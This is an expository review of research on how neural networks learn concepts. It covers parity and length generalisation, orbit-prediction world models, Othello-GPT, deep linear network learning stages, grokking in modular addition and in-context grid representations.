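In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the space of possible weights computes each function. They proved that a transformer with random weights will almost certainly have some long inputs for which no single bit flip changes its answer. Every bit flip changes parity, so on long enough inputs random weights have zero probability of computing it with a fixed margin of confidence.

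If you chose the answer for every row by tossing a coin, the function would have at least one of these rows about 63% of the time. For a random transformer and long enough inputs, the probability is 100%, so this bias isn't simply a result of there being more functions with such rows.

Kövér and colleagues call functions without such rows "provably unlearnable", which is misleading for inputs of ordinary length. Their theorem also covers "Is the first bit a one?", yet they found that transformers learn this function reliably at moderate lengths. Training can evidently find weights that random initialization almost never produces. The theorem describes where training starts, and Hahn and Rofin's narrow valleys better explain why training has trouble learning parity.

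### Rules that do not extend to longer inputs

A network can also learn a function on its training inputs but fail to extend it to other inputs. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues studied this with 20,910 networks and 15 tasks in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022). The Chomsky hierarchy ranks formal languages by the kind of grammar that generates them, and each level corresponds to a kind of memory. Regular languages need only a fixed number of states. Context-free languages also need a stack, where only the top item is accessible, and context-sensitive languages need a tape whose cells are all accessible.

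The researchers compared transformers with four kinds of recurrent network, which read one symbol at a time and carry a set of activations forward. The four were a plain recurrent network, an LSTM (which is better at keeping information and counting), a plain network with an added stack, and a plain network with an added tape. They trained each network on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested it on sequences of 41 to 500. The transformers had to answer without writing intermediate steps.

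The table shows average accuracy in percent for some of the tasks, using the best of at least ten training runs. Guessing gives 50%, or 20% for sorting.

| Task and level | Plain recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | With stack | With tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (regular) | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse a string (context-free) | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Repeat a string (context-sensitive) | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100 |
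| Add binary numbers (context-sensitive) | 50.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 52.7 | 100 |
| Multiply binary numbers (context-sensitive) | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
| Sort symbols (context-sensitive) | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 |

Delétang and colleagues counted a task as solved if a network reached 90% accuracy. The plain recurrent networks solved all four regular tasks and none of the others. Networks with a stack solved 7 of the 15 tasks, and those with a tape solved 11. The transformers solved only two, sorting and checking whether the first and last symbols match. More training data didn't help networks that had failed to extend a rule, even when they could fit the training data perfectly.

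The successful networks seem to have found general methods. On parity, the activations of a recurrent network formed four clusters, one for each combination of the parity so far and the last symbol read. Networks with a stack learned to reverse a string by putting each symbol on the stack and then taking them off. These methods are better evidence of a concept than high accuracy on short strings would be, because the network applies the same rule to every string.

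The transformers probably failed partly because of how they represent position. Training on 40-symbol inputs never includes position 150, and Delétang and colleagues found that the network's first-layer activations looked completely different at that length. Kozachinskiy and colleagues' construction shows that the architecture does have a solution to parity, despite the poor score. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have missed weights that would have worked.

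Later work has made these failures look less permanent. Griffiths and colleagues report that better ways of representing position substantially improve how well networks handle longer inputs. They also point out that people struggle with sentences with many nested clauses, and that linguists usually attribute this to limited memory rather than ignorance of the rule. Limited memory may also explain some of the networks' failures.

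Newer recurrent architectures such as Mamba keep their updates simple enough to train in parallel. Whether they can handle parity depends on which multipliers the design allows. A network can track parity by storing one number and multiplying it by −1 whenever it reads a 1, so that the sign shows whether the number of ones so far is odd. Mamba originally allowed only multipliers between 0 and 1, which can't change the sign, but Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues found that allowing negative multipliers lets such networks learn parity. This doesn't refute the parallelism tradeoff, since shallow circuits can also compute parity.

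*DeltaProduct* (2025) describes another design, which combines several updates for each symbol. It reports the best of three runs for networks trained on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested on sequences of 40 to 256. Choosing the best run, as Delétang and colleagues also did, is a good way to find out what an architecture can learn, but it hides how often training fails.

### How much of the bias belongs to the architecture?

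A network's bias also depends on its starting weights. In *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026) showed how much they matter by giving the same transformer two kinds of starting weights. The transformer had to learn to produce sequences that alternate between two numbers from 0 to 99, such as "5 42 5 42". A person who knows the pattern needs only one example to continue it.

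The transformers that started from random weights trained on five batches of 100 sequences, with one weight update after each batch. Their output then scored an average of 0.062 for matching the target, on a scale from 0 to 1. Copies that started from weights produced by meta-learning (learning to learn) averaged 1.00 after a single batch.

The meta-learning worked like this:

1. Take the current starting weights and train a copy briefly on one pair of numbers.
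2. Measure how well the trained copy produces the right sequences.
3. Adjust the starting weights so that brief training will work better next time.
4. Repeat with other pairs.

The meta-learned networks also had an orderly internal structure. Tenenbaum and McCoy took the weights of a network trained on the pair 1 and 5, added those of one trained on 2 and 6, and subtracted those of one trained on 2 and 5. The resulting network produced sequences of 1 and 6 without training on them. Such arithmetic worked much less reliably with networks that started from random weights or had gone through ordinary pre-training.

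The comparison doesn't count the extensive training on closely related tasks that was needed to find the good starting weights. But it shows that transformers with random starting weights are slow to learn this task because of those weights, not the architecture itself. Earlier training can't expand what the architecture can represent, but it can make some functions much easier to learn.

Meta-learning may also help networks extend rules to longer inputs. Griffiths and colleagues cite work in which meta-learning on a suitable collection of formal languages let a network learn new ones from a few examples and handle long sequences better. They think ordinary pre-training on text can also be a kind of meta-learning, because it teaches a language model to learn new tasks from examples in its input, with no further change to its weights.

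The training objective also affects which rules a network learns. To turn "The boy who is smiling is tall" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is", which belongs to the main clause. A learner who has seen only simple sentences might instead move the first "is" and get "Is the boy who smiling is tall?" Futrell and Mahowald describe a 2018 experiment in which recurrent networks learned a rule like this one, based on word order. In 2025 Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a more realistic objective, and their language models learned the rule based on sentence structure. So results from one training method are weak evidence about what an architecture can learn.

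### Adding memory and running code

Delétang and colleagues tested recurrent networks with a stack or a tape as extra memory. A plain recurrent network has to fit everything it remembers into a fixed set of activations, so it can't keep an exact copy of an arbitrarily long string. A tape removes that limit, but the network still has to learn how to use it and needs enough time to compute the answer. In the standard method of multiplying two numbers, the number of steps grows with the square of their length. These networks performed only one step per symbol, which may be why even the tape didn't help them multiply.

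A chain of thought gives a model memory and computing time, because the model can read what it wrote earlier and do more work with each new word piece. External memory can add even more computing power. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 2023 proof by Schuurmans that it can make a transformer Turing-universal.

A language model that can run code only has to write a program that computes parity, instead of computing parity within the network. The program starts with the answer "even" and switches it for every 1, so it needs only a few lines however long the row of bits is. By running it, the model can get the right answer for a row of a million bits, although it would probably fail if it had to answer in one pass. Training still has to make the model good at recognising when a problem needs such a program and at writing the right one.

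## Does a network that predicts well find the theory behind the data?

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His ellipses predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but they didn't explain why orbits have that shape. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that acts between any two bodies:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

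In Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies depends on their masses, *m*₁ and *m*₂, the distance *r* between them and a constant *G*. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. The same law covers tides and falling stones, which Kepler's ellipses don't describe.

A network trained only to predict where planets will be next has a task much like Kepler's. Vafa and colleagues tested whether such a network would also learn Newton's concept of force.

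### Training a transformer on orbits

They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that the network could handle positions the way a language model handles word pieces. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion of these binned coordinates to predict the next position.

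The network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems that weren't in its training data. R² measures how much of the variation in a quantity the predictions account for, and a perfect score is 1. Even 100 steps ahead, the network's average squared error was about a thousandth of what you would get by assuming that the planet hadn't moved.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, meaning they trained it further on a new task, which was to predict the force on each of the eight planets in our solar system. They gave it the correct force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

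To see what law the network might be following, the researchers fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then applied symbolic regression, a method that searches for a short formula to fit numbers. It produced a different formula for each of five samples of the network's predictions, and none was Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which leaves out the distance and the star's mass. As a check, the researchers gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and had it predict each force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from those predictions in all five samples.

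The experiment by Vafa and colleagues is good evidence that the fine-tuned network had no stable law of gravity. But their conclusion that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample goes further than the evidence. The five samples were random draws of 1,000 points from the same test set, so they didn't differ systematically. When no short formula fits a set of predictions well, small differences between samples can change which formula the search picks.

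They also tested three general language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 points and the force on it at 10 of them, but the prompt didn't say that these values were forces. Most of each model's predictions for the other points were poor. Newton's law surely appeared many times in the models' training text, but they didn't apply it here.

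### The inductive bias probe

A network might have trouble with force for some reason specific to that quantity, so Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It uses the idea of a state, which is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. In Newton's theory, the state of a solar system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A learner that has this theory should generalize from even a few examples of any new function of the state in a way that is consistent with the theory.

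Their simplest case is a marker on a line with five positions. It starts at position 1, and each symbol in a sequence moves it right, moves it left or leaves it in place. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The test works like this:

1. Give each position the label 0 or 1 at random.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 sequences, each with the label of the position where it ends.
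3. Record the copy's predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat the whole procedure 100 times with new random labels.

A network should always make the same prediction for two sequences that end at the same position, and should often make different predictions for two that end at different positions. The probe scores each of these separately, scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The probe needs both scores because a network that predicted 0 for every sequence would get a perfect score for sameness without distinguishing any positions.

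Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. The networks received only lists of moves. The table gives the scores of five architectures first trained to predict the next symbol or move.

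| Architecture | Line: same state treated alike | Line: different states told apart | Othello: same state treated alike | Othello: different states told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |

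All five had learned their original tasks. Their top prediction was always legal on the line and legal at least 99% of the time in Othello. Their probe scores fell as the number of positions on the line grew, and the transformer consistently did worst. In a version of the probe for orbits, the transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

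In both domains and for every architecture, the networks were worse at telling apart states with the same legal next moves. On the line, for example, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves, while the two ends don't. For the transformer on Othello, the score was 0.458 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for boards with different ones. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the whole board, the reconstructed board was often wrong in places but still had exactly the right set of legal moves.

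The original training may explain this. It penalises a network for predicting the next move badly, but not directly for confusing two boards that have the same legal moves. Those boards may allow different moves later in the game, but a transformer can reread the full list of moves each time, so it doesn't need to keep an accurate record of the board.

However, the probe is a harsh test for Othello. If a good player saw 100 boards labelled by coin toss, she would look for a pattern, perhaps in the corners, and expect two boards that differ by one disc to have the same label. She would do badly at telling states apart even though she could see every disc. A fairer test is whether the model treats identical boards alike. On this test, training on Othello gave the transformer no advantage. It scored 0.703, while a transformer with random starting weights scored 0.708.

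Vafa and colleagues also asked more natural questions about the board, such as whether black or white has more discs, and earlier training on Othello moves helped a lot with these. A transformer with that training answered the disc question with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one without it. The training helped all five architectures on all three questions of this kind.

They say that networks with better probe scores also did better on these questions, but they report the correlations without their signs. For a question about discs on the edge of the board, they report 0.96. Recalculating it from their published scores for all ten networks, with and without earlier training, gives −0.96, so better probe scores went with worse answers. One untrained network accounts for much of this, but the correlation among the five trained networks is still about −0.6. These figures are no evidence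 that the probe predicts how useful a network will be on new tasks.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

Earlier studies of Othello had reached a more favourable conclusion. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on lists of moves with no information about the rules or the board. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports that up to 99.99% of its moves were legal. When Li's team retrained it on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play, 99.98% of its moves in ordinary games were still legal, which a memorised table of responses could not have achieved.

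Probes could read the board from the network's activations, though at first only nonlinear probes seemed to work. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations, also works if it labels each disc as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. This labeling suits the network's task because the rule for legal moves is then the same on every turn. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that a linear probe works even on a single-layer version of the network.

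*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how researchers also changed these activations, pushing those for an empty square in the direction that stands for the current player's disc. The network's predicted moves changed accordingly, so it does use this information. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on Othello and found that they had learned very similar features of the board.

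These findings are compatible with the poor scores on the inductive bias probe. The interventions test whether the network uses its representation of the board to choose legal moves, while the probe tests whether it relies on that representation when it has to learn something unrelated from 100 examples. A representation that developed for choosing moves doesn't necessarily guide how the network learns an unrelated task.

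The two kinds of test also examine different concepts. The interventions edit individual squares, whereas the inductive bias probe concerns the identity of whole boards. Othello-GPT could have good concepts of "my disc" and "your disc" at each square without any unit that represents the whole position. That would explain why earlier training helped with counting discs but not with coin-toss labels. The concepts for single squares seem to meet this report's definition, since networks can use them both to choose moves and to answer new questions.

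Vafa and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis which found that Othello-GPT uses many separate rules of thumb. Such rules could easily produce a board that is good enough for finding legal moves but wrong elsewhere.

### Three changes to the orbit experiment

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up. Liu's team made three changes, none of which involves a formula for gravity.

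The first was to drop the bins and give the network ordinary coordinates. With 7,000 bins, the network starts with a random list of numbers for each bin, so two neighbouring bins are as unrelated as two at opposite ends of the solar system. It has to learn from the data which ones are close together. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa's team had released and found that it had learned this only roughly: a linear probe recovered a bin's true coordinate from its list of numbers with an R² of about 0.86. The force depends on distance, which a network can't work out reliably without accurate positions.

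They measured how much the bins matter on a simpler problem, a point oscillating along a line. The remaining error in the learned map, 1 − R², was roughly proportional to V^1.33 / D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins multiplies this error by about 2.5, and the network needs about 2.2 times as much data to offset the increase.

Vafa and colleagues had also tried continuous coordinates but found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues explain that when a network feeds its own predictions back in, it makes a small error at each step, and with continuous coordinates nothing stops the errors from growing. In their tests, the simulated planet often fell into the sun or flew off into space. So their second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with imperfect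 inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates worked better than bins at every training set size they tried.

The third change was to shorten the context window, the number of past positions that the network can use. In Newton's mechanics, two recent positions are enough to predict the next one if you know the strength of the sun's pull. For a short time step Δt, approximately:

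next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. For example, suppose a planet follows a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the sun's pull gives it an acceleration of 1, and Δt is 0.2. The planet is at (1, 0) and was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one step earlier. Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.0199, 0.1987). The sun's pull subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, giving a predicted position of (0.9799, 0.1987). The true next position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

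A network with a window of two positions therefore benefits from computing the force. One with a window of 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to the path so far and continue along it. Liu and colleagues trained both kinds and used linear probes to look for the quantities each method needs. For the ellipse, these were the lengths of its two axes and a vector pointing towards the planet's closest approach to the sun.

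| Window | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse | Long forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | more accurate |

The change was gradual at window lengths in between. The difference between 0.9 and 0.999 is larger than it looks, because the probe can't account for 10% of the variation at 0.9 but only 0.1% at 0.999. Still, both networks contained a lot of information about both theories. This is expected, because a planet's position and velocity determine its whole ellipse once the sun's pull is known.

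### How much did the experimenters contribute?

A transformer with a window of 100 could also have used Newton's method by ignoring the 98 oldest positions, but training led it to a different solution. So one design choice, the length of the window, determined which concepts formed most clearly, even though the architecture allowed both solutions.

Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew Newton's law and that its equation needs two. A researcher who didn't know the law and picked the window with the best forecasts would have picked the longer one and found ellipses. Liu and colleagues rightly reply that locality, the idea that the future depends on the immediate past, is a very general assumption that doesn't build in any particular law. But locality doesn't determine how many past positions to allow.

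The number of past positions a network needs also depends on the problem. Liu and colleagues gave every sun the same pull, whereas the stars in Vafa's simulations had different masses. A planet with a given position and velocity curves more sharply around a heavier star, so two positions aren't enough to predict the next one. The network would need at least a third to work out the pull. Liu's network found how force depends on distance, but its problem was easier because it never had to infer a mass.

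A linear probe can find force in a network's activations even if the network never used force as a step in its calculation. If the activations contain the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next, rearranging the equation above gives the force along each coordinate as a weighted sum of those positions, which a linear probe can compute. The probe also recovered the overall strength of the force, which is harder to explain this way because it isn't a weighted sum of positions. But Liu and colleagues didn't alter the force activations to see whether the predicted orbit changed, as researchers did with Othello-GPT's squares.

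They acknowledge that a probe can detect only what the researcher chooses to test for. They tested for force and the parameters of an ellipse because Newton and Kepler had already supplied those concepts, and the network didn't output a law.

Calling the long-window network a curve-fitter, as Liu and colleagues do, understates how much theory a Keplerian model contains. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) contrasts two imaginary machines that predict where Mars will appear in the sky. One draws a smooth curve through the recorded positions. The other represents the orbit by its period, shape and orientation, and calculates the positions from these. The second machine has a theory, although a narrower one than Newton's. The long-window network is closer to this machine than to the first.

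*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports similar evidence from a model trained on the simulated positions and velocities of planets, without physical labels. The model's internal activity oscillated at frequencies that matched Kepler's law, which implies that a planet's orbital frequency is proportional to the size of its orbit raised to the power −1.5. The fitted exponent was −1.4991. But any model that tracks how long each orbit takes will show this relation, because the simulated planets obey it. Once again, the researchers knew which two quantities to compare.

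### Did fine-tuning destroy the evidence?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) make a different objection to Vafa and colleagues in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They think the original network had learned a good deal about force and that fine-tuning overwrote it. When they repeated the orbit experiment, predictions from a linear probe on the unchanged network had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force in new conditions. After they fine-tuned the whole network, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network had computed some of the information about force that the first probe used.

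They also found that fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most and weakened those layers' information about speed and distance, but not about mass. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's predictions had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true force, as if the sun were pushing the planet away.

Some of the difference between the fine-tuning and probe results may come from the data. The fine-tuning data contained stars of only one mass, while the probe trained on 10,000 examples from the much more varied simulations. The probe was also only partly successful, with an average error of 24.5% and poor results on Venus and Uranus. The best formula that symbolic regression found for its predictions contained a 1/r² term, but also a nested sine function that isn't in Newton's law. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, well below the 0.999 that Liu and colleagues reached with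 a short window.

Internò and colleagues show that fine-tuning can overstate or understate what a network had already learned. In a simulation of exploding stars, their networks predicted the next state badly, and linear probes found almost no information about the gas's internal energy. Fine-tuning still reached a correlation of 0.71, so it must have taught the networks something new.

But their result doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues, who asked whether a network would apply what it had learned to a new problem. Information is of little use to a network if ordinary fine-tuning erases it, even if a specially trained probe can extract it. Together, the two studies suggest that the network had an approximate representation of force but couldn't readily reuse it, which falls short of a concept as this report defines one.

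### Better forecasts and better physics

It's still unclear whether more data and larger networks can close the gap. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested five architectures on eight kinds of physical system under 25 sets of conditions. Larger models, prior training and more complex data improved some results but didn't reliably help the models in conditions unlike those they had trained on.

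Researchers can also supply some of the physics during training. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained transformers on 100,000 simulated orbits. Some of the networks also had to predict the planet's angular momentum, which depends on its mass, distance and sideways speed and stays constant along an orbit. Across five training runs, this extra task reduced the average squared error in forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14, in units based on the distance from the earth to the sun. The networks didn't use their angular momentum predictions to make forecasts, so the task must have changed how they represented the orbit. But the researchers had to provide the correct values, and therefore the concept.

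Christou and colleagues then gave each network 25 examples of the force on a planet and tested how well it predicted the direction elsewhere. A score of 1 meant exactly the right direction, and 0 meant a right angle to it. An ordinary transformer averaged 0.337. The best of nine designs averaged 0.544. It was trained on positions relative to the star, with the added task of predicting how its own activations would change as the planet moved. These force results come from a single training run, so the ranking might change with another.

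The design that learned force best did not forecast best under ordinary conditions. A network with a built-in way of comparing the positions and motions of different bodies had less than half that design's forecasting error, but learned the direction of the force less well. Liu and colleagues had found the same kind of mismatch when they varied the length of the window.

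## Do networks reorganise their concepts during training?

Children seem to learn some concepts in stages rather than by steady refinement, and so do some neural networks, even though each training step changes a network's weights only slightly. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) showed how small steps can produce stages, using a network simple enough that they could calculate its whole course of learning.

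### Why broad distinctions come first

The paper's smallest example has four living things and five properties. Only the canary and the salmon can move. Only the canary can fly, only the salmon can swim, only the oak has bark and only the rose has petals. The network receives one item at a time and has to predict its properties.

The network is deep because it has a layer of units between input and output, and therefore two sets of weights. It is also linear, meaning its units output their weighted sums unchanged. A shallow linear network, with one set of weights from input to output, can represent everything the deep one can, because multiplying the deep network's two sets of weights together gives a single set that produces the same outputs. Any difference in how the two networks learn therefore can't come from what they can represent.

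Saxe and colleagues break the data down into distinctions, each of which links a group of items to the properties that tend to go with them. The distinction between animals and plants accounts for more of the data than the one between birds and fish, so it has a greater strength, *s*. If *a*(*t*) is how much of that strength the deep network has learned by time *t*, then:

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

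Here, *a*₀ is the starting value, which is close to zero because the network begins with small random weights. The constant *e* is about 2.718, and τ is a unit of time that gets longer as the training steps get smaller. As time passes, *a*(*t*) approaches *s*.

Suppose *a*₀ is 0.001. The network reaches half of *s* when *t* = (τ/2s) × ln(*s*/*a*₀ − 1), which is about 1.3τ for a distinction of strength 3 and 3.5τ for one of strength 1. The shallow network instead follows *b*(*t*) = *s*(1 − e^(−t/τ)) + *b*₀e^(−t/τ), where *b*₀ is its starting value. The table shows how much of each distinction the two networks have learned.

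| Time | Deep network, strength 3 | Deep network, strength 1 | Shallow network, either strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1τ | 12% | 1% | 63% |
| 2τ | 98% | 5% | 86% |
| 3τ | 100% | 29% | 95% |
| 4τ | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| 5τ | 100% | 96% | 99% |

At 2τ, the deep network can tell animals from plants but barely distinguishes a canary from a salmon. The shallow network learns both distinctions at the same rate, so it has no such stage.

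The deep network learns slowly at first because each of its two sets of weights changes in proportion to the size of the other, and both start small. As one set grows, the other changes faster. In the shallow network, the speed of learning depends only on the remaining error, which is largest at the start. For a distinction of strength 3, the shallow network initially learns about 500 times faster than the deep one.

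The stages also depend on the starting weights. If *a*₀ were 0.1, the deep network would be halfway through learning the two distinctions at about 0.6τ and 1.1τ, so the stages would largely overlap.

Between stages, the deep network makes mistakes that it couldn't have learned from any example. When it has learned about animals but can't yet tell birds from fish, it treats the salmon much like the canary, so its prediction that salmon can fly strengthens for a while before weakening again. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children who believe that worms have bones. They also prove that a shallow network never makes such mistakes.

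These stages aren't conceptual change in Carey's sense, because the distinctions come from the data and stay the same throughout while the network learns each one better. Learning to tell birds from fish refines the category of animals but leaves it in place. The network also learns in jumps even though its depth adds no expressive power, so a jump in learning, such as children's sudden grasp of counting, doesn't by itself show that a learner's expressive power has increased.

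The theory also predicts which categories the network can find without anyone labelling them. Take 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, and suppose that 40 of the items form a category with 40 characteristic properties. Each of these properties occurs in an item with probability *p* = 0.4 inside the category, and every property has a background probability of *q* = 0.1. Saxe and colleagues define the category's coherence as:

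coherence = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × (40 × 40) / √(1,000 × 1,600)

The first factor is 0.09 / 0.09 = 1 and the second is about 1.26, so the coherence is about 1.26. The network learns a category only if its coherence is above 1, so it learns this one. With 30 items and 30 properties, the coherence would be 0.71 and the network wouldn't learn the category. In this case the limit comes from the data, since the same network could represent either category.

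### From memorised answers to a general method

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small transformers learned to answer every question in their training data, but only much later began to answer new ones correctly. They called this delayed jump grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what happened inside such a network.

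The researchers trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock. This clock had 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 = 37, because 150 is one full turn plus 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The transformer was trained on 30% of them and tested on the rest. It soon got all the training questions right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other questions rose to nearly 100%.

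The trained network had turned addition into rotation. The simplest version of the method works like this:

1. Turn each number into an angle, as on a clock face. On this clock, 100 is at about 318.6° and 50 is at about 159.3°.
2. Add the angles. The sum is 477.9°, which is one full turn plus 117.9°.
3. Find the number at that angle, which is 37.

The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine and combines these values with trigonometric identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the angle of the sum. The right answer scores 1, the highest possible value.

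With only one circle, however, some wrong answers would score almost as well as the right one. The network used five circles, on which each step from one number to the next covers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times the usual angle. An answer off by 8 scores 0.998 on the first circle, because 8 × 14 = 112 times the usual angle is almost a full turn, but it scores −0.99 on the second. If all five circles count equally, this answer scores a total of about 1.4, while the right answer scores 5.

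To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Removing the pattern for any one of the five circles made the network perform much worse, while keeping only those five patterns reduced its loss by 70%.

They could then go back through the training and measure the loss in two new ways. For one measure, they kept only the five patterns to see how well the rotation method worked by itself. For the other, they removed those patterns to see how well the network could answer its training questions without that method.

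| Passes through the data | What happened | How the researchers explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The training loss fell, with or without the five patterns | The network memorised answers |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The training loss without the five patterns rose, and the loss with only those patterns began to fall, but performance on new questions stayed poor | The network gradually built the rotation method |
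| 9,400 to 14,000 | The weights shrank sharply and performance on new questions suddenly improved | The network lost its memorised answers |

So the new method had been growing for thousands of passes before the jump in accuracy. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls every weight towards zero. Both methods answer the training questions, but the rotation method needs smaller weights. Their networks didn't grok without weight decay or a similar pressure, and the delay disappeared when the networks had enough training data.

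This change is qualitative, though it happened in gradual steps. The network went from a table of memorised answers, which isn't a concept by this report's definition, to the rotation method, which sorts pairs of numbers the network has never seen by their sum. But the method didn't replace an earlier concept, unlike heat and temperature, which replaced the Florentines' "degree of heat". The researchers also identified the five patterns by studying the finished network, and they acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when such a change will happen.

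*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found grokking in an image generator that had to produce a picture of the sum, so grokking isn't limited to transformers that receive numbers as symbols. In the simplest case, where each number always had the same picture, the network also used trigonometric identities, although *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can lead to different mechanisms. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) proposes restricting the architecture so that the network has less freedom to memorise, which should let it skip the initial memorisation phase.

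### New patterns without new weights

A language model can also change how it represents familiar words while its weights stay fixed. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a 4 × 4 grid and listed the words they reached on a random walk across it. They gave the list to the language model Llama-3.1-8B without mentioning the grid, and the model had to predict a word next to the current one on the grid.

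With a long enough list, the model mostly predicted valid neighbours. When the researchers averaged its activations for each word and plotted these averages along the two directions in which they varied most, the 16 words formed a recognisable grid. In a similar test with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer but on opposite sides of the ring in a later one.

Strong associations from training remained alongside the new pattern. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the two main directions in the model's representations still showed the ordinary order, and the new order appeared in the third and fourth. But with enough examples, the model's predictions followed the new order.

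Park and colleagues think the model inferred the grid's structure and used it to make predictions. Andy Arditi offers a simpler explanation in an ICLR Blogposts article, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. An induction circuit is a pair of attention mechanisms that together follow the rule "if B followed A earlier, predict B when A appears again". The first copies information about each word into the next position, and the second looks up what followed the current word earlier in the list. Consecutive words in the list are always neighbours on the grid, so this rule gives valid answers without any map of the grid.

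Arditi switched off parts of the model to test this. Switching off the 32 attention heads that looked most like the lookup part reduced accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, but the grid remained visible in the activations. Switching off the 32 that copy information from the previous word reduced accuracy to about 0.30, and the grid disappeared. Switching off 32 other random heads left accuracy at about 0.85.

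The grid may therefore be a side effect of copying. Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random list of numbers and added to it the average of its neighbours' lists. This step alone produced a clear grid. But copying starts with the second word, and Arditi admits that it doesn't explain why the grid becomes visible only after many words.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that both mechanisms operate. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring that used the same words, and found the two patterns in separate directions of the model's activations. They also moved activations from a run with one pattern into a run with the other. The model's predictions changed to match the first run's pattern, even for pairs of neighbours that had never appeared together in the second run.

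This last result is weaker than it sounds, because those pairs could have appeared in the first run, and the transplanted activations could simply carry the words that the model had looked up there. The paper's measure of how well the activations fit the ring also got slightly worse as the list grew, rising from 0.785 to 0.828 (lower is better). The two separate patterns are better evidence, since simple copying might have blended them.

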